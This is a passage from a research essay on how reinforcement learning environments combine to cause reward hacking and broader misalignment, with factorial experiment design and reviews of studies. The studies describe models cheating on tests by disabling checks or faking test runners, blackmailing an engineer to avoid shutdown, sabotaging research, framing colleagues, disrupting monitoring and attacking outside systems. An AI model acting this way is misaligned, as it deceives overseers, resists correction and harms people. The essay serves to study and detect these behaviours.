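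There is evidence that a disposition to exploit rewards carries over between tasks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to exploit the scoring of coding tasks and found that its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though sycophancy wasn't rewarded. They report that training on three kinds of exploit together amplified the effects further. Their training also rewarded the model for evading a detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coding tasks.

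Effects that carry over in this way could still be additive. They interact only if the first environment changes what the model learns from the second.

A study presented at the ICML conference in 2026 comes closer to testing that. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes its four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate flaw:

- In one, the writing style of a prompt hinted at whether unsafe answers would bring reward.
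- In another, the model graded its own answers and faced only occasional audits.
- A third scored summaries by their overlap in wording with a reference.
- The last let the model edit the field that held its score.

In the first two games, models found the exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more. In the summary game, the scoring rewarded the exploit from the start. IBM Research reports that learning one exploit generally helped a model succeed at another and discover it sooner.

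Faster discovery is an interaction of the kind described above, because experience in one game changes how the model learns in the next. The post gives no rates or step counts, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Like other effects on timing, the interaction may disappear in a longer run.

### One environment supplies the discovery and another the reward

In a more extreme case, the model would almost never try the behaviour that an environment rewards, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

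Suppose environment B has a loophole, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any attempt. Over 100,000 attempts, the model has a 9.5% chance of using the loophole at least once. If training on environment A raises the chance per attempt to one in 10,000, the model will almost certainly use it at least once. A may not reward the exploit much itself, and could raise the chance just by making the model more likely to open the right file.

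GRPO can then amplify the discovery quickly. If one attempt in a group of eight passes by cheating and the other seven fail, the formula from the first section gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65, about twice what each passing attempt gets when three pass. Any honest attempts that also passed would get the same advantage as the cheating one, so loopholes are more dangerous where honest attempts usually fail.

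This dependence on earlier learning is familiar for capabilities. *To Mix or To Merge* explains that its coding and tool-use training could hardly have started without preliminary fine-tuning, because the base model produced too little well-formed code and too few valid tool calls to earn reward. The model that failed at SciWorld until it saw expert demonstrations had the same problem.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about cheating. In its environment, the model combines given numbers to reach a target and writes its answer into a program, but it can also edit the target or the test that checks the answer. The training reward depends on whether the test passes and on basic formatting. The experimenters can check the arithmetic separately, so they know when the model cheated.

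Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that hadn't cheated, the results form a two-by-two table:

| Fine-tuning data | Cheating before reinforcement learning | Cheating after reinforcement learning |
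|---|---|---|
| Without the cheating solutions | Near zero | Near zero |
| With the cheating solutions | Near zero | 96.3% |

In this pattern, both causes are necessary. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model before the second stage would have found nothing wrong.

The details fit the idea that the model learned how to cheat from the examples. The fine-tuned model almost always cheated by disabling the check in the test file, one of the methods o4-mini had used. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number instead. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning on data with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating solutions led to a cheating rate of around 80% in each case, but the model began to cheat sooner with the larger shares. In two other small models, the 5% share also led to a lower final rate than the larger shares did, so the examples probably do more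 than provide a first success.

The model also cheated outside the training environment. On the HumanEval programming problems, the share of apparently successful answers that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages. It cheated differently here, by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into its answers, which suggests a more general disposition to exploit tests. A second language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

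In this experiment, the discovery came from fine-tuning on fixed texts. It is still a conjecture that one reinforcement learning environment can supply the discovery for another, but it is more plausible given the finding that one exploit speeds up the discovery of another. An experimenter could test it by training on A alone, B alone and both, logging when the exploit first appears in each environment, and removing A partway through some runs. If A supplies only the discovery, removing it at the start should prevent the model from exploiting B, but removing it after the model has begun to do so should make little difference.

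### Rates have floors and ceilings

Effects can also fail to add up because a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. On AIME 2024, the five specialist models in *To Mix or To Merge* gained 21.62, 5.57, 8.65, 11.77 and 1.56 points. Adding these gains to the starting score predicts an impossible 105.2% for the joint model. The same limits apply to single test problems. On AIME 2025, six of the nine ties were problems that both models solved either every time or never.

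Measures of disposition also have ceilings and floors. If one hackable environment raises the cheating rate to 79%, another can add at most 21 percentage points, however much it strengthens the habit. Similarly, if a model misreports only 1% of the time, an environment that teaches honesty can lower that rate by at most one percentage point.

Adding effects in log-odds instead of percentage points avoids predicting rates below 0% or above 100%. The odds of a behaviour with rate p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, and each value corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%.

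Suppose a model misreports 1% of the time after training on neither A nor B, and 5% of the time after training on either one alone. In percentage points, each environment adds 4, so the prediction for both is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%. In terms of odds, the baseline is 1/99 and each environment raises it to 1/19, which multiplies it by 5.21. Adding the two effects in log-odds means multiplying the odds twice:

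odds with both = (1/99) × 5.21 × 5.21 = 0.274

which is a rate of 0.274/1.274 = 21.5%. If the experimenter then observes 21.5%, there is an interaction of +12.5 percentage points and no interaction at all in log-odds. If the experimenter observes 9% instead, the effects add in percentage points, but the interaction in log-odds is negative.

Other scales give other predictions for the same environments:

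| What the experimenter assumes | Predicted rate with both |
|---|---|
| Each environment adds a fixed number of points | 9.0% |
| Each environment is an independent cause of misreporting | 8.8% |
| Each environment multiplies the odds | 21.5% |
| Each environment multiplies the rate | 25.0% |

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding whether to delete an environment, because the harm usually depends on how many episodes go wrong. A misreporting rate of 21.5% means 215,000 misreports in a million episodes. A developer who expected 90,000 would want to know about the other 125,000, regardless of the log-odds.

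Log-odds are more useful for comparing effects on backgrounds with very different rates, or for predicting an untested mix. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities, and adding a fixed amount to one token's score changes that token's log-odds by exactly that amount. Effects might therefore add in log-odds, but a misreport results from many tokens and actions, so this is only a reason to try that scale first. The second row of the table is the right comparison for testing whether two environments cause misreporting independently of each other.

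The choice of scale matters particularly for environments that protect against a behaviour. Suppose honesty training divides the odds of misreporting by four. It would lower a baseline rate of 1% to 0.25%, a change of 0.75 percentage points that an add-one experiment could easily miss. In a mix that would otherwise produce a rate of 20%, it would lower the rate to 5.9%, a change of 14 points. The effect in log-odds is the same in both cases, but a developer who judged the environment by its add-one effect in points might discard it as useless.

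Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If an environment raises a score on one background and lowers it on another, it will do so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Question answering had these opposite effects on math scores in Ding and colleagues' experiments, so rescaling can't remove that interaction. The same is true if an environment has no effect on one background and a real effect on another, as in the invented cases where either environment is enough or both are necessary. But an effect that looks like zero may just be too small to detect when scores are near the floor.

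Changing the scale can also remove only part of an interaction. For AIME 2024, adding the five specialists' gains in log-odds predicts 91.7% for the joint model, which is below 100% but still well above the 81.2% it scored. Duplication between domains could explain the remaining gap, as could the joint model's fewer training steps on each domain.

Log-odds are hard to estimate when a behaviour is rare. If a model misreports in 10 of 1,000 episodes, its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.9%, which is a narrow range in percentage points but almost a fourfold range in odds. If it never misreports, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity, and the usual fix of adding half a case to each count makes the result depend heavily on the number of episodes. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, and publish the raw counts for every mix so that others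 can repeat the calculation on a different scale.

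## How can a model be safe in chat and misaligned in agentic tasks?

On any scale, a rate describes one evaluation context, and a mix that looks harmless in chat may do damage elsewhere. Anthropic had this problem with Claude 4, its leading family of models in 2025. In fictional scenarios where the models worked as agents with tools, they sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

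- The safety training may have rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
- Training meant to build capabilities may have generalised badly.
- The safety training may have left agentic situations uncovered, so that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AIs.

Anthropic researchers now think a gap in safety training coverage is largely responsible for the misalignment in agentic tasks. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

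### Experiments on the gap

Kutasov and colleagues tested models on "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of example transcripts and measured how often it took the bait, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Size (tokens) | Misaligned |
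|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, keeping only transcripts where the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice transcripts are ordinary chats in which the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Yet training on them lowered misbehaviour in agentic tests as much as training on near-copies of those tests, which used 28 times as many tokens. Chat training can therefore change agentic behaviour, depending on what it teaches. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was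 19%.

Another experiment started with a base model, which has only been pretrained. Training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The most relevant experiment used reinforcement learning. The original safety environments mostly consisted of a harmful request in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message but added more elaborate system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. With these versions mixed in, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, by a "small but significant" amount. The comparison can't show whether the tools or the system prompts helped, because both changed together. A 2×2 factorial experiment could separate their effects.

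### Does the gap explain the misbehaviour?

These experiments show that better safety training lowers the blackmail rate, but not that its absence caused the blackmail. Safety training could lower the rate even if capability training had raised it.

To test the other explanations, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning on environments that target harmlessness. Alignment improved during the run, even in the version without special preparation. This is good evidence that the safety environments weren't rewarding misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about capability training, because the run used only harmlessness environments.

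The baseline with the 65% blackmail rate appears to have had only light fine-tuning after pretraining, so a model can blackmail people without extensive capability training. Capability training could still make the problem worse.

There is some evidence that a model can be safe in chat and misaligned in agentic tasks. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of multi-step tool use, then tested it on similar scenarios. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of tests. After training on records generated to be benign, it did so in 15.5%. After training on adversarial records, the rate was about 24%, and filtering the harmful actions out of those records hardly lowered it. The models learned by imitation, and the paper describes the resulting misalignment as narrow, so this is only indirect evidence about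 reinforcement learning on capabilities.

A direct test would be to remove the capability environments from a production mix and repeat the agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues give training with and without a suspect environment as a simple example of how Anthropic tests such hypotheses.

### Four mixes in two contexts

The gap in coverage could also matter when an environment actively teaches misbehaviour. Suppose a developer has a hackable coding environment and a chat safety environment, trains on all four combinations, and tests each model in chat and in agentic work. These are invented rates of misaligned behaviour:

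| Evaluation context | Neither | Hackable coding only | Chat safety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1% | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| Agentic | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |

The model trained on both is safe in chat and misaligned in agentic work. It is tempting to say that the two environments interact to produce a hidden problem, but the arithmetic gives a different answer. The interaction between the environments is

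chat: (1 − 1) − (15 − 1) = −14 points

agentic: (20 − 1) − (20 − 1) = 0 points

The hackable coding and safety training environments interact only in chat, where safety training removes all the harm that hackable coding does. The safety training doesn't carry over to agentic work, where hackable coding adds 19 points with or without it.

What differs between contexts is the effect of each environment. This is an interaction with the evaluation context:

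context interaction = effect in agentic work − effect in chat

When hackable coding is in the mix, adding chat safety lowers the chat rate by 14 points and leaves the agentic rate unchanged, so its context interaction (the agentic change minus the chat change) is +14. An interaction with context can be a reason to extend the safety training to the context it doesn't affect, whereas an interaction between environments can be a reason to change which ones the developer combines.

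The leave-one-out effects show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Environment left out | Leave-one-out effect in chat | Leave-one-out effect in agentic work |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable coding | 0 | +19 |
| Chat safety | −14 | 0 |

A developer who scored the models only in chat would conclude that the hackable environment is harmless, because the rate is 1% with or without it. One who scored them only on agentic tasks would conclude that the chat safety environment is useless. Adding hackable coding to the baseline would have revealed its effect even in chat, where the rate would have risen by 14 points, because the baseline has no safety training to mask it.

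Pooling chat and agentic tests into one score can still hide the effect. If nine tests in ten are chats, the full mix scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9%, and the mix without hackable coding scores 1%. The 19-point effect shrinks to 1.9 points, which could be easy to miss with only a few training runs.

Testing in a second context requires no new training runs, and it can be relatively precise because each model serves as its own comparison. If the rates in both contexts have a standard deviation of σ between runs and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

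σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ at 4 points, this is 5.7 points if the two rates are uncorrelated and 2.8 points if ρ is 0.75. But the correlation may well be low when a disposition depends on context, because the rate in one context is then a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

### Failing to reach agentic work, or making it worse

If the last agentic rate in the invented table had been 35% instead of 20%, the interaction in agentic work would be (35 − 1) − (20 − 1) = +15 points, and the mix itself would have made things worse. Chat safety training might cause this if the model learned from the contrast between the two environments that its rules apply only in conversation.

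A developer who looks only at the finished model can't distinguish these possibilities, since it is safe in chat and misaligned in agentic work in both. The comparison that separates them is between the model trained on both environments and the model trained on hackable coding only, with both tested agentically:

| Agentic rate with hackable coding only | Agentic rate with both | What chat safety training does in agentic work |
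|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Removes as many points as it does in chat |
| 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| 20% | 35% | Makes the misbehaviour more common |

This comparison needs only two of the four mixes. With σ at 4 points and three runs of each mix, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/3) = 3.3 points, so differences of 14 or 15 points would be easy to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about ten runs of each.

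No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for broad misalignment after reinforcement learning on both environments. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) came closest in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which measured reward hacking. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution that forbids gaming evaluations. They then trained it on hackable coding environments, either alone or with questions about the constitution mixed in. A second model graded the answers, which made up about a quarter of the text generated at each step.

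Khursheed and colleagues tested the models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models trained with the constitution questions cheated no less than those trained on hackable coding alone. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but what the models learned from them in conversation didn't carry over to code. For reward hacking, this resembles the table row where both rates are 20%.

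The experiment had little chance of revealing whether the questions reduced broader misbehaviour, because the models showed almost no emergent misalignment after either kind of training. The models had also learned the constitution before the hackable training began, so the comparison measures the effect of continuing safety training. Starting it for the first time might have a larger effect. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that mixing in more safety training, or using agentic tasks for it, might work better.

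Their results also raise doubts that tools separate the two contexts. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks both with and without tools. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of single-turn writing tasks with exploitable grading, the models trained on the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same hackable training. In this case, the contexts may differ mainly in whether the model writes code or prose.

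Another result suggests that safety training sometimes removes only part of a model's misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied the same problem by fine-tuning models on fixed examples. They mixed the insecure code that had produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with ordinary helpful chats, in various proportions. Then they asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked them once in plain form and once with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The rates of misaligned answers were:

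| Model | Share of insecure code | Plain questions | With the code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the harmful training data. Making 10% of the data benign hid the problem almost completely on plain questions. When the prompt included the template that served as the cue, raising the benign share from 10% to 80% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only 2.7 percentage points. The cue was a small change, since the questions stayed the same and the model had no tools. The training was also supervised, so the results may not carry over to a mix of reinforcement learning environments.

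On some questions, such as one offering the model a single wish, models trained on a mix with less insecure code gave more misaligned answers than models trained on a mix with more. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six GPT-4o models at each of three proportions, and the confidence intervals at the highest and lowest points didn't overlap. This is the closest published result to the invented case where the mix itself makes things worse. But it involves only a few of the eight questions, and average misalignment across all eight rose steadily with the share of insecure code.

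The order of training made a large difference. Training GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 benign chats lowered the rate with the template to 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400. That is still ten times the rate on plain questions. Chat training may therefore reach other contexts better when it comes last than when it is mixed in throughout, although the amounts of data also differed.

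### General and conditional lessons

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful examples either by changing its overall tendencies or by learning a tendency tied to features such as a code template. Benign data counteracts the overall change but may leave the tied tendency in place, because benign chats seldom contain the features that trigger it.

*RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026), an essay without new experiments, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Jan Betley, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, argues that a hackable environment teaches a model that hacking is acceptable in general and also that it is acceptable in situations like that environment. In his account, other environments cancel the general lesson, but part of the conditional one survives. The model ends up adopting whichever persona earns the most reward in a given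 context.

The separating comparison can test this explanation. In the invented table, hackable coding alone adds 14 points in chat and 19 in agentic work. Suppose 14 of those 19 points come from the general lesson, and chat safety training cancels that lesson everywhere. The agentic rate with both environments should then be 20 − 14 = 6%. If it stays at 20%, the safety training must itself have taught a lesson that applies only in chat. Betley's explanation therefore fits best if safety training has some effect on agentic work.

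*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to misbehave only under certain conditions, even within a single environment. The researchers trained 11 open models with GRPO in three chat environments. A language model played the users and scored replies by how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded short-sighted advice. The prompt described these users as insecure and easily persuaded in one environment, while in the other two the model being trained had to infer what they wanted from their writing style.

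In one example, a trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin, but advised a tired new parent who asked about smoking to see a healthcare provider. Averaging over users would understate how badly the model treated the gameable ones, just as pooling chat and agentic tests understates misalignment in agentic tasks. Each run used only 600 training prompts. The effect of model size on this tendency differed between environments, which is relevant to whether the same environment affects different starting models in the same way.

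Betley also expects a stronger good persona to lead to more motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a conclusion it already favours. Khursheed and colleagues found this when they rewarded their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. For 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on a constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One of these models reasoned that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". Safety training can therefore change the way a model misbehaves without changing how often it misbehaves.

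### Hacker-Opus, and tests with a visible grader

Hacker-Opus, the model that Qi and colleagues trained on 80 hackable environments, shows a different contrast. It attacked outside systems in simulated cybersecurity tests, but appeared aligned when there was no evident grader or no reward for misbehaving. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

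The starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations. The difference between it and the trained model is an add-one effect, with the whole group of 80 environments as the unit added. This is good evidence that the added training taught the model to attack, but it doesn't identify which environments were responsible. One of the 80 might be enough, or the behaviour might require many of them together. A first step would be to train two new models from the same checkpoint, one on each half of the environments. If both halves led to attacks, removing one environment at a time would probably achieve little.

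Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic assessed the incidents with its own production models and couldn't identify a single root cause. It hypothesises that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment environments explain why biased reasoning has become less common in newer models.

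Hacker-Opus's behaviour fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. On this view, the model has one policy, and it looks safe in ordinary chats because they contain no sign of a grader. On Betley's view, training has tied different personas to different contexts, and a visible grader is only one possible cue for switching between them.

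An experimenter could compare the two views by varying the tests, with no further training:

| Test | If the model seeks reward | If a bad persona is tied to agentic work |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, no evident grader | Safe | Safe |
| Chat, evident grader that rewards misbehaviour | Misaligned | Safe |
| Agentic, no evident grader | Safe | Misaligned |
| Agentic, evident grader that rewards misbehaviour | Misaligned | Misaligned |

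A developer who compares only ordinary chats with graded agentic tasks (the first and last rows) can't tell the views apart. For Hacker-Opus, the evidence favours reward-seeking. The model gave dangerous advice, which doesn't require tools, to satisfy a grader, and it looked aligned when there was no clear grader.

A comment below *RL creates split personas* quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about a model trained on a broad range of production reward hacks. This model also appeared aligned where reward or grading wasn't prominent, and it showed no signs of classic emergent misalignment. The passage may describe the same experiment as *RL creates split personas*, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

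Betley leaves open whether each explanation is correct for a different kind of misalignment. Reward-seeking doesn't easily explain why a Python template would trigger misaligned answers in models that had never had a grader. He concedes that split personas don't really explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning continues.

### Choosing the tests

The context that triggers misalignment can be much narrower than chat or agentic work. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

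A developer who doesn't know which data was harmful is unlikely to guess such a cue. Someone running an add-one or leave-one-out experiment knows which environment they are adding or removing, so they can build a test that shares its tools, templates and style of instruction but has different tasks. They should also run the test on the models trained without that environment, since an unusual prompt may change the rate of misaligned behavior by itself.

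A low rate of misbehavior on a test that closely resembles the safety training is weak evidence that a model is safe elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on synthetic honeypots and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of its safety training may have applied only to the Claude character.

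Agentic tests also have to score both what the model writes and what it does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models working as chatbots with models that could use tools, and found cases in which a model wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway. It distinguishes unsafe advice, blocked attempts at unsafe actions, and unsafe actions that succeed. A grader that reads only the final message would record a refusal as safe even if the model had made the prohibited call, and the environment that taught this behaviour would appear to have no effect.

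Anthropic's audits before release did not detect the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside its permitted targets.

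## Does the same environment have the same effect on a different starting model?

Testing a suspect environment on a small model takes far less compute than testing it on the model a developer plans to release, but the result is useful only if the environment affects both models in a similar way. The same problem arises when a developer reads about an experiment on another company's model.

### One more factor

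The background of an effect includes the starting model, so a factorial design can treat the model as one more factor. If f_m(S) is the rate of a behaviour after training model m on mix S, then

effect of i on model m = f_m(S with i) − f_m(S)

and the interaction between environment and model is the difference between this effect on one model and on another. Each model needs its own baseline. Suppose two models both misreport in 12% of episodes after training on the same environment, but one started at 2% and the other at 10%. The environment added 10 points to one rate and 2 to the other, which a comparison of the trained models alone would miss.

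How well one model predicts another depends on how much the effect varies between models. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between models and σ, as before, the standard deviation between runs. An experimenter measures the effect on n models, with r runs with the environment and r without it on each, and uses the average to predict the effect on a new model. The typical error of that prediction is

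√(τ² + τ²/n + 2σ²/(nr))

With τ at 8 points, σ at 4 and a budget of 18 runs, the options are:

| Models | Runs of each mix per model | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.6 |

Running more seeds on one model barely reduces the error, and no number of runs brings it below 8 points. If τ were 1 point instead, the effect measured on a single model would predict the effect on the new one to within about 2.4 points. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the ones tested, which is doubtful when they are small and the new one is large.

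Some effects carry over between models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* reports that training models to use a search tool made them issue more harmful queries once a short trigger had started a search. This happened in Qwen and Llama models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and with two training algorithms. Other effects depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on one set of exploits made GPT-OSS models use unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Similar training had that effect on Qwen models only when the prompt asked them to. This experiment used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but a developer who tested only Qwen models, with prompts that didn't ask for hacking, would have missed the effect.

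### Reproducing Anthropic's result on open models

In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model became misaligned in unrelated tests after learning to cheat in the company's production coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute. They used four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The models worked on competition programming problems and could defeat the environment's tests in three ways, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the problems, so honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

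The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described them and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described the exploits. The prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention the exploits. A misconfiguration also produced a set of runs with both the documents and the prompt.

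Golechha and colleagues trained each model at three strengths of the penalty for drifting from a reference model in the prompted setting, and with two seeds and no penalty in the document setting. These are the overall misalignment scores they list for runs that learned to cheat, with the prompted runs limited to those without a penalty:

| Model | Prompt only | Documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
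| Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | Did not learn to cheat | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Not listed | Did not learn to cheat | Not listed |

The documents seem to have more than doubled Olmo 7B's score and made no difference to Olmo 32B's. That would be an interaction between the model and the way it learned about the exploits, but the prompted and document runs of Olmo also differ in other ways. The prompted runs started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, whereas the document runs started from base models and added a shorter round of instruction tuning. Golechha and colleagues also changed the training settings in the document runs to encourage exploration.

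They did make a cleaner comparison within each setting by training control models in the same environment with the exploits disabled. In the document setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker despite its higher score, because its control had also become more misaligned. In the prompted setting, most models became more likely to disrupt their monitoring or frame a colleague, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed.

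The settings also ranked differently by severity than by rate. Golechha and colleagues found more egregious examples in the prompted setting than in the document setting, although some document runs had higher rates. They found the worst examples in runs that combined the two. They chose the transcripts by hand and had no severity scale, so these comparisons can't show how much worse one setting was than another.

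GPT-OSS 20B and Olmo 7B had almost the same overall score in the prompted setting, but their rates for individual behaviours differed widely. GPT-OSS disrupted its monitoring in 18% of tests and framed a colleague in 4%, while Olmo disrupted its monitoring in 1% and framed a colleague in 18%. The overall score also appears to include two tests that Golechha and colleagues say they removed. For the first Olmo 7B document run, the four remaining rates average 19.3%, but the published score is 12.8%, which is their sum divided by six.

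Variation between seeds makes these results even harder to interpret. The models from the two Olmo 7B document runs framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. If each figure comes from about 100 episodes, as the whole percentages suggest, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so the two seeds produced models that behave differently. Error bars based only on test answers would not include this variation between seeds, and two seeds are too few to estimate it well. Checkpoint choice adds more variation, because Golechha and colleagues chose most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked.

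*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used more runs, four or five per condition, in another open environment. It also found that reward hacking increased misalignment, whether a prompt or synthetic documents described the hacks. Its error bars reflect only the variation among test answers pooled across runs, so they too leave out most of the variation between seeds.

Both studies found that training on the documents could raise misalignment before any reinforcement learning. In the UK study, this happened in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B but not in the two smaller models. Anthropic had reported no such rise in its own model. A developer who compared the finished Olmo 32B with the original would therefore blame the coding environment for misalignment caused by the documents.

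### Cheating without broader misalignment

The coding environment had no effect on GPT-OSS in the document setting because the models never learned to cheat, so this result doesn't show what cheating would have done to them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) report a more informative result. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, until both cheated reliably, and still found almost no other misalignment.

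These models did not learn about the exploits from a prompt or documents. Their environments were nearly all software tasks, some adapted from existing sets and some built so that no single trick would work everywhere. GPT-OSS still found such a trick, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before exploits like this, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi announce that it would cheat.

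The two models could learn different things from the same environment. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, GPT-OSS learned to make the test software skip all tests. Kimi never found an exploit there, so it was rewarded only for honest work even though the environment was hackable. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that they had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

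The habit of cheating carried over to some new tasks. The trained models cheated more than the originals on ImpossibleBench, on School of Reward Hacks and in a chess test where the model can tamper with the game. In a maze task, they seldom looked for the file that held the reward function, but they exploited it the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a strong general drive to seek reward.

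On the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's experiment, scores were close to zero before and after training. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted its monitoring, but the original Kimi did too, so this isn't evidence that training had an effect. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant differences. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model partway through training that cheating was evil and forbidden. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

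They don't report a set of repeat runs for each model, and say they may have tried too few seeds and settings, so they could have missed misalignment that appears in only some runs.

### Why was there so little misalignment?

Yudelson and Ivanov offer several explanations, and readers added others in the comments below *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. Each suggests an experiment, which should include a control with the exploits repaired:

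| Possible explanation | Experiment |
|---|---|
| These two models resist it | Train Olmo 32B in the same environments |
| The exploits were too varied to teach one identity as a cheater | Keep the tasks and vary the number of exploits |
| The environments were nearly all software | Replace half with hackable tasks of other kinds |
| The training was too short or badly tuned | Add steps and seeds, and vary the settings |
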